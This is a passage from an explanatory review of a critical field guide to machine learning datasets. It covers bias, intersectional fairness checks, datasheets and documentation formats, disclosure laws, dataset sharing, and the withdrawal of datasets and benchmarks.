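| Representation: who is in the data, and from whose point of view | Image datasets for self-driving cars contain too few darker-skinned pedestrians | Often, if someone adds the missing people |
| Artefacts: accidental clues that let a model cheat | A model detects pneumonia from marks that particular hospitals leave on X-rays | Yes, once someone notices the clue |
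| Spurious tasks: the model has nothing real to learn | A model "predicts" sexual orientation from dating photos, using stereotypes of grooming | No |
| Careless labelling or documentation | Makers of face datasets don't explain how they assigned gender and race | Only if someone can still recover the information |

The guide's quotation about spurious tasks is hard to follow because it leaves out the words "given artifacts". The original point is that models can succeed at these tasks only by using accidental clues.

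Fixing a dataset can reintroduce the flaw the fix was meant to remove. Paullada and colleagues describe a dataset of questions about pictures that researchers rearranged to make a harder test. Others then found that randomly generated answers did well on it.

### Awareness, then action

Ciston proposes two steps, awareness and action, in place of quick fixes. Users should first find out which categories the dataset assumes, what those categories mean and what power they carry. They should then change the project if the categories are too reductive, oppressive or harmful, and abandon it if the system might add to an imbalance of power or oversimplify complex identities.

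The test for abandoning a project is very broad, because most systems that sort people give somebody power over them. Ciston also doesn't ask what would happen if nobody built the system. Without a detector, the investigators of Syrian war crimes would have had to watch far more footage themselves or leave most of it unwatched.

Ciston recommends intersectional approaches for both steps. Intersectionality, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw, is the idea that people who belong to several disadvantaged groups face problems that a study of each group separately can miss. Suppose a lending model wrongly rejects these shares of creditworthy applicants, with equal numbers in each group:

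| | Women | Men | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rural | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| Urban | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The model wrongly rejects rural women three times as often as rural men, even though comparing all women with all men, or all rural with all urban applicants, would show no difference.

This check is possible only if the dataset records both characteristics. *FairRF* (2026), which presents a method for improving fairness, tests intersecting groups on only three of its datasets because the others don't have two sensitive attributes. Each division also makes the groups smaller, and researchers may be tempted to drop the smallest. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) found that even studies of fairness frequently leave out minority groups.

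For Ciston, intersectionality also means prioritizing, throughout the project, the people a system affects most. The guide collects advice from several writers on how to do this. Pratyusha Kalluri suggests asking how a system shifts power, and Kamal Sinclair asks whether the people affected will have any influence over it. Catherine Nicole Coleman recommends managing bias, as libraries have long had to do, instead of trying to eliminate it.

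Ciston advises users to consult affected communities at almost every stage but, apart from a brief mention of in-kind support, doesn't say what those communities should receive. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) argues that participation is work and warns of "participation-washing", in which a project takes a community's time and approval without giving it much in return.

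### The case for technical fixes

A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets promises "more robust datasets" to users who work to reduce bias (part 2), but warns against "bias-focused quick fixes" (part 7). These positions are consistent if reducing bias is different from removing it, and part 7 accepts that quantitative methods can "patch key issues or improve accuracy". But if nobody agrees on what bias is, users can't tell whether they have reduced it. They would do better to name a particular harm, such as wrongly refusing loans to rural women, and count how often it happens before and after each change.

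Some technical methods do well by such counts. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) presents STABLE, a method that aims to keep a model close to a chosen fairness target when the mix of people changes. The researchers trained income models on census records of 80,000 Californians and tested them in 11 other states, where the white share of residents ranged from 68% to 95%. STABLE stayed closest to the target across all 11, while two other methods overshot it in every state. This is good evidence that technical work can help with the problem Ciston raises of using data far from where they came from. Other methods did worse. One, Shifty, was right only about half the time on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting which defendants in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested again.

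Results like that suggest that improving fairness reduces accuracy. Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, reply that researchers often measure accuracy against biased records. They argue that fairness and accuracy could support each other if users first corrected the data to represent a "fair world". Somebody would still have to decide what a fair world looks like, so Ciston's objection to supposedly neutral categories applies here too.

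Ciston's main objection is that accuracy doesn't settle whether a system should exist. A model could be equally accurate for everyone and still do a job that no model should do. More complete data can even make things worse, as in Ciston's example of racist criminal sentencing, where "completeness may do more harm". COMPAS shows how this could happen, because its labels record whether police arrested someone again within two years, not whether that person committed another crime. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, its residents will be arrested more often for the same behaviour, and adding more of their records would only strengthen a model's prediction that they are dangerous.

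This is a good argument against using such records to build a system, but a poor one against collecting them. ProPublica's journalists used records of this kind to show that risk predictions used by American courts were unfair to Black defendants, which they could not have done if those defendants had been missing from the data.

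## Documenting, sharing and retiring a dataset

Throughout *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets*, Ciston tells users to write down what they changed in a dataset and why. Ciston recommends using a datasheet, a form that Gebru and colleagues proposed in a March 2018 draft and published in 2021. Kate Crawford, one of the guide's editors, was one of those colleagues.

The idea of a datasheet comes from electronics, where every component has a sheet describing how it behaves, how it performed in tests and how to use it. In the 2020 version of the proposal, Gebru and colleagues explain that small differences between components can have serious consequences for a whole system, and that biases in a dataset can spread in a similar way. But electronics manufacturers also follow international standards for production and testing. Datasets have no comparable standard tests,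 so readers of a datasheet mostly have to trust what the dataset's makers report.

The questions fall into seven groups. The samples below are shortened.

| Group | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the makers create the dataset, and who paid? |
| Composition | Is any information missing from individual items, and why? |
| Collection process | Who collected the data, and how much did they earn? |
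| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the makers keep the raw data too? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | Do other people's licences or restrictions apply to the data? |
| Maintenance | How will users learn that a version is obsolete? |

An earlier draft of the questions had a separate group on legal and ethical considerations. Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies and found that teams were more likely to answer the legal and ethical ones if these were spread among the other groups. After lawyers reviewed the draft, Gebru and colleagues also replaced compliance questions with factual ones, so that dataset makers wouldn't have to make legal judgements. For example, a maker now states whether the data reveal people's health or sexual orientation, and the reader has to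 work out which laws apply.

Gebru and colleagues don't want dataset makers to automate datasheets, because writing one is meant to make them think. In the 2020 version, they add that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains and isn't a tool for tracking provenance or versions. The limit on provenance matters because Ciston sends the guide's readers to datasheets to find out where data came from. Readers might learn from a datasheet that photographs came from a certain website, but they would need other records to trace a particular photograph.

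### From disclosure to judgement

Many of the guide's questions come from *Datasheets for Datasets*, but Ciston asks them of different people and expects the answers to have more effect.

| | *Datasheets for Datasets* | The guide |
|---|---|---|
| Intended reader | Makers, who write the answers, and users, who read them | Users of a dataset that someone else made |
| Moment of use | Before collection, then again before release | Before choosing a dataset, during the project and afterwards |
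| Form of question | Factual: did people consent, and to what exactly? | Evaluative: does their consent cover this project? |
| After a bad answer | The maker discloses it and the user decides what to do | Look for another dataset, reduce the harm, or don't build the system |

The two roles meet when a user changes a dataset and shares the result. Ciston advises anyone who makes such a derivative dataset to write a new datasheet that cites the original and explains each change. The guide's example is a user who adds a column showing whether each person answered a survey online. Ciston doesn't write out the entry, but for the invented survey of 1,000 households used earlier to illustrate missing incomes, it might look like this:

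| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did you add? | A column called "answered online": yes for 640 households, no for 310, unknown for 50 |
| Why? | To check whether people report different incomes on a web form than to an interviewer |
| How? | "Yes" if the original record has a browser code, "no" if it has an interviewer's number, "unknown" if it has neither |
| What is wrong with it? | The answer is unknown for 15% of rural households but only 2.5% of urban ones |
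| What should nobody use it for? | Estimating who has internet access, since some households with a connection chose an interviewer |
| Is the original available? | Yes, unchanged, at the survey's own website |

The fourth answer is probably the most useful to the next user. Anyone who drops the unknowns will lose rural households at six times the rate of urban ones, and the column's name doesn't indicate this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar entries for missing values: why the user filled the gaps as they did, why they didn't delete the rows, and what the filled cells now mean.

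Ciston also asks how the user will handle ethical problems that the new dataset creates. In this example, the people who filled in the web form may not have known that it stored a browser code, so the user should find out what they agreed to. Sometimes nobody can answer such a question. When Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for a collection of film reviews that other researchers had assembled, they marked some answers as unknown. They recommend answering as many questions as possible rather than skipping the datasheet.

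### How complete documentation is

Later formats make documentation shorter or easier for software to read. Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) developed Data Cards, structured summaries for readers with different levels of expertise, by making 22 cards with 12 teams at a large technology company. Croissant describes a dataset in standard fields that programs can search, and an extension adds responsible-AI information such as how people labelled the data. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML support Croissant.

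Researchers can also use Croissant's fields to measure how much dataset makers document. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) looked for 30 of these fields in 602 papers that introduced datasets and found an average of 19.2 per paper. In the 102 papers whose results people checked, 35.6% of the responsible-AI fields were empty, compared with 11.9% of core fields such as the name and licence.

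Over 90% of the 602 papers described their dataset's uses and limitations. Fewer than a quarter reported when the makers collected the data, what was missing, or how they had filled the gaps. Without those details, users usually couldn't tell whether it was safe to drop incomplete rows.

These figures have two weaknesses. A language model filled in the fields for the other 500 papers without human checks, and the study counted only information in the papers, although makers may put more on a dataset's web page. But *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) examined the documentation of 100 popular datasets from four repositories and found a similar pattern. Instructions for use were the most common information, while maintenance and how the data came about were very poorly documented.

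Makers have reasons to leave such things out. Gebru and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that datasheets take time and can expose an organisation to legal risk, and *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) cites research showing that organisations have little incentive to write them. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has now created an incentive by requiring everyone who submits a dataset from 2026 to include a Croissant file with responsible-AI metadata. This should leave fewer datasets with no documentation, though authors in a hurry can still fill in the metadata badly.

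### Should software write the documentation?

Arda and colleagues argue that there are now too many datasets for people to document by hand. Hugging Face hosts over 500,000 public datasets, and users created more than 32,000 a month in 2025. The argument is good for existing undocumented datasets, since many of their makers have moved on, but weaker for new ones, because each maker has to describe only their own.

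Gebru and colleagues object to automating datasheets because writing one can change how makers build the dataset. Somebody who reads the questions before collecting data might decide to pay workers more or ask for consent, but software that extracts answers from a finished paper runs too late to prompt those changes.

Arda and colleagues also tested the accuracy of 24 extraction systems. The best, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.709 out of 1. Newer models would probably do better, but no model can extract what the authors never wrote down. When people checked an earlier model's answers, the most common error was an incomplete answer (43% of errors), and invented information accounted for under 10%. Some fields are also ambiguous. The annotators couldn't agree on whether a dataset's "publisher" was the website hosting it, the conference where the paper appeared or the authors' employer.

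One compromise is for software to write a draft and the maker to correct it, which is how Arda and colleagues intend people to use their tool. In *BenchmarkCards* (2024), benchmark creators confirmed most of the information about their work in the generated cards, but corrected some links, dataset sizes and data sources. People may accept too much of a draft. When Arda and colleagues had ten papers checked again, starting from a different model's answers, the ranking of the systems stayed stable, but the results favoured the model that had supplied the starting answers and, slightly, others from the same family.

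The best evidence that datasheets change behaviour comes from Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, who asked machine learning engineers to think aloud while they worked with unfamiliar training data for facial recognition. Those who had a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often than those without one, and relied on it heavily to understand the problems. This supports using datasheets but doesn't settle whether to automate writing them, because Boyd studied people reading a datasheet, while Gebru and colleagues worry about the people who should be writing it. An accurate datasheet might help readers just as much if software had written it.

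### What the law requires

Some disclosure is now required by law. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they used for training, following a template from the AI Office. California's AB 2013, passed the same year, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a description of their training datasets online. The description must cover the data's sources, any personal information or copyrighted work it contains, and how the developers cleaned it.

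Ciston only recommends publishing this kind of information, whereas the two laws require it of people who release models or systems. Neither law would normally apply to someone who only shares a modified dataset. The Californian law also covers developers who substantially modify a system, for instance by retraining it, which could include some of the guide's readers. Like datasheets, both laws are mainly about disclosure, so a developer can report a problem with a dataset and still use it.

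### Sharing and looking after a dataset

Ciston wants users to make their datasets as available as they can within the existing terms and consent agreements, with plain-language instructions that people affected by the data can follow too. If there are reasons to restrict access, the user's storage plan should be at least as secure and long-lasting as the original's. Someone should agree to take over the dataset when the team moves on.

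The guide suggests two sets of principles for this work, FAIR and CARE. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. To meet these principles, a user lists the dataset in a repository with a clear licence, standard file formats and a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journal articles have. CARE, a set of principles for Indigenous data governance, stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics.

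A dataset can do well on the FAIR principles and badly on the CARE principles. The diabetes records of the Akimel O'odham, for example, were easy to find and reuse but brought the community little benefit. Ciston doesn't say which principles should take priority when they conflict, but the advice to respect consent agreements first and then share widely suggests that a community's restrictions should come before convenience.

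Open access also makes a dataset harder to recall, because nobody can notify anonymous downloaders of a mistake. Zhao and colleagues recommend that users register before downloading, as they must for the image dataset ImageNet. Ciston mentions this kind of access as an option without explaining when to choose it. It seems well suited to a dataset about people, because some of those people may later ask to withdraw their data.

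Users also have to monitor the original dataset. Ciston tells them to check its website regularly and decide in advance what they will do if the makers change or remove it, such as revising their own version, updating a model or asking the community for consent again. Users can automate part of this with scripts, which one dataset curator described to Zhao and colleagues, that periodically test whether each item is still available at its source. Zhao and colleagues suggest keeping spare data to replace lost items, so that the mix of people in the dataset stays the same. But if an item disappeared because somebody deleted their own photograph, the user should probably delete their copy too.

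### Withdrawn datasets that stayed in use

In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) studied what happened when the makers of six well-known datasets withdrew all or part of them. Both of the guide's editors co-wrote the paper.

| Dataset | Criticism | What the makers did | Did it keep circulating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Offensive categories for people | Removed over 600,000 images, and later blurred some faces | Yes, in its uncensored form |
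| Tiny Images | Slurs and offensive images | Withdrew it, explained why and asked people to delete their copies | Yes |
| MS-Celeb-1M | Included private individuals, without their consent | Microsoft deleted it and told the *Financial Times* that the research challenge was over | Yes |
| Duke MTMC | Broke the university's research ethics rules | Deleted it, and a lead author apologised in the student newspaper | Yes |
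| MegaFace | May have broken an Illinois privacy law | Stopped distributing it, saying it had met its goals and was a burden to maintain | Yes |
| HRT Transgender | Used YouTube videos without the creators' consent | Said they had stopped giving access three years earlier | Not reported |

Ciston writes that all six datasets stayed in use after their withdrawal, which slightly overstates the evidence. Luccioni and colleagues report no continued use of HRT Transgender, and ImageNet's makers withdrew only part of their dataset.

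Deleting a dataset may not stop people from using it. Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, but less than two months later somebody uploaded it to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents, and researchers went on to use the data in hundreds of published papers. The repository Papers with Code marked it as withdrawn, but that public notice wasn't enough to stop its use either. Tiny Images also kept circulating even though its makers had asked people to stop using it.

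Derivative datasets can also remain active after their source is withdrawn, as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 did after the withdrawal of Tiny Images, on which they are based. A user who checks only the website of the dataset they downloaded could miss the withdrawal, so they should also check the datasets it was derived from.

### How to withdraw a dataset properly

The 2022 conference version of the framework lists six elements of a proper withdrawal and applies them to FaceFeels, a fictional dataset of six million faces scraped from the web to train emotion detectors:

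- **Reasons:** The lab explains that it has doubts about the scraping, the science of detecting emotions and the harm that users could do.
- **Plan:** It emails everyone who downloaded the dataset and asks another repository to delete its copy. A plan should also name any derivative datasets that may have to go.
- **Appeals:** Users have 30 days to object or ask for more time, and the lab answers within 15.
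- **Timeline:** The lab removes the files 30 days after the announcement.
- **Later access:** It keeps one copy for researchers who audit systems or study fairness, and refuses anyone who wants to train facial recognition or emotion detection.
- **Publication check:** Authors with permission to use the data attach the access rules to their papers. Conferences ask all other authors to confirm that they haven't used withdrawn datasets.

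Keeping a copy of FaceFeels is hard to reconcile with Ciston's rule on consent, since the people in it never agreed to be included. But without a copy, nobody could investigate what a system trained on those faces had learned.

Luccioni and colleagues also want every dataset to have a DOI, which would still lead to the withdrawal report after the files were removed. They cite research showing that only about 3% of computer vision datasets had a DOI. They propose that a leading conference or professional body keep a central list of withdrawn datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) suggests that existing repositories publish withdrawal reports, and notes that withdrawn datasets still appear in peer-reviewed papers.

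The publication check is the only element that gives users much reason to comply, because a conference can reject their paper. As Luccioni and colleagues acknowledge, the check can't stop companies that train models privately and publish nothing. Regulators can go further. A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the photo app company Ever to delete photographs belonging to people who had deactivated their accounts, along with the models it had built from users' pictures.

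### Retiring benchmarks

San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, apply the framework to the datasets that researchers use to test and compare models. A benchmark can harm nobody and still need replacing because its scores no longer mean much. They give seven possible grounds for withdrawing one:

- Models already score close to the maximum.
- Models have seen the answers in training.
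- The mix of answers is so uneven that a model can do well by guessing the common one.
- Too many of the labels are wrong.
- The task no longer matters.
- The benchmark rests on assumptions that no longer hold.
- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed.

Maintainers can also withdraw only part of a dataset. In MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, a study found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but in only about 6.5% of questions overall. The maintainers could withdraw the virology questions and correct the errors in the rest.

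Luccioni and colleagues leave the decision to retire a dataset to its makers, but San Joaquin and colleagues would also let government agencies and industry panels withdraw a benchmark, subject to appeal. They argue that AI companies have little incentive to give up tests that make their models look good, and that some benchmarks no longer have anyone in charge. Replacing a benchmark also takes fewer resources than replacing training data, because researchers can run the new test on existing models without retraining them.
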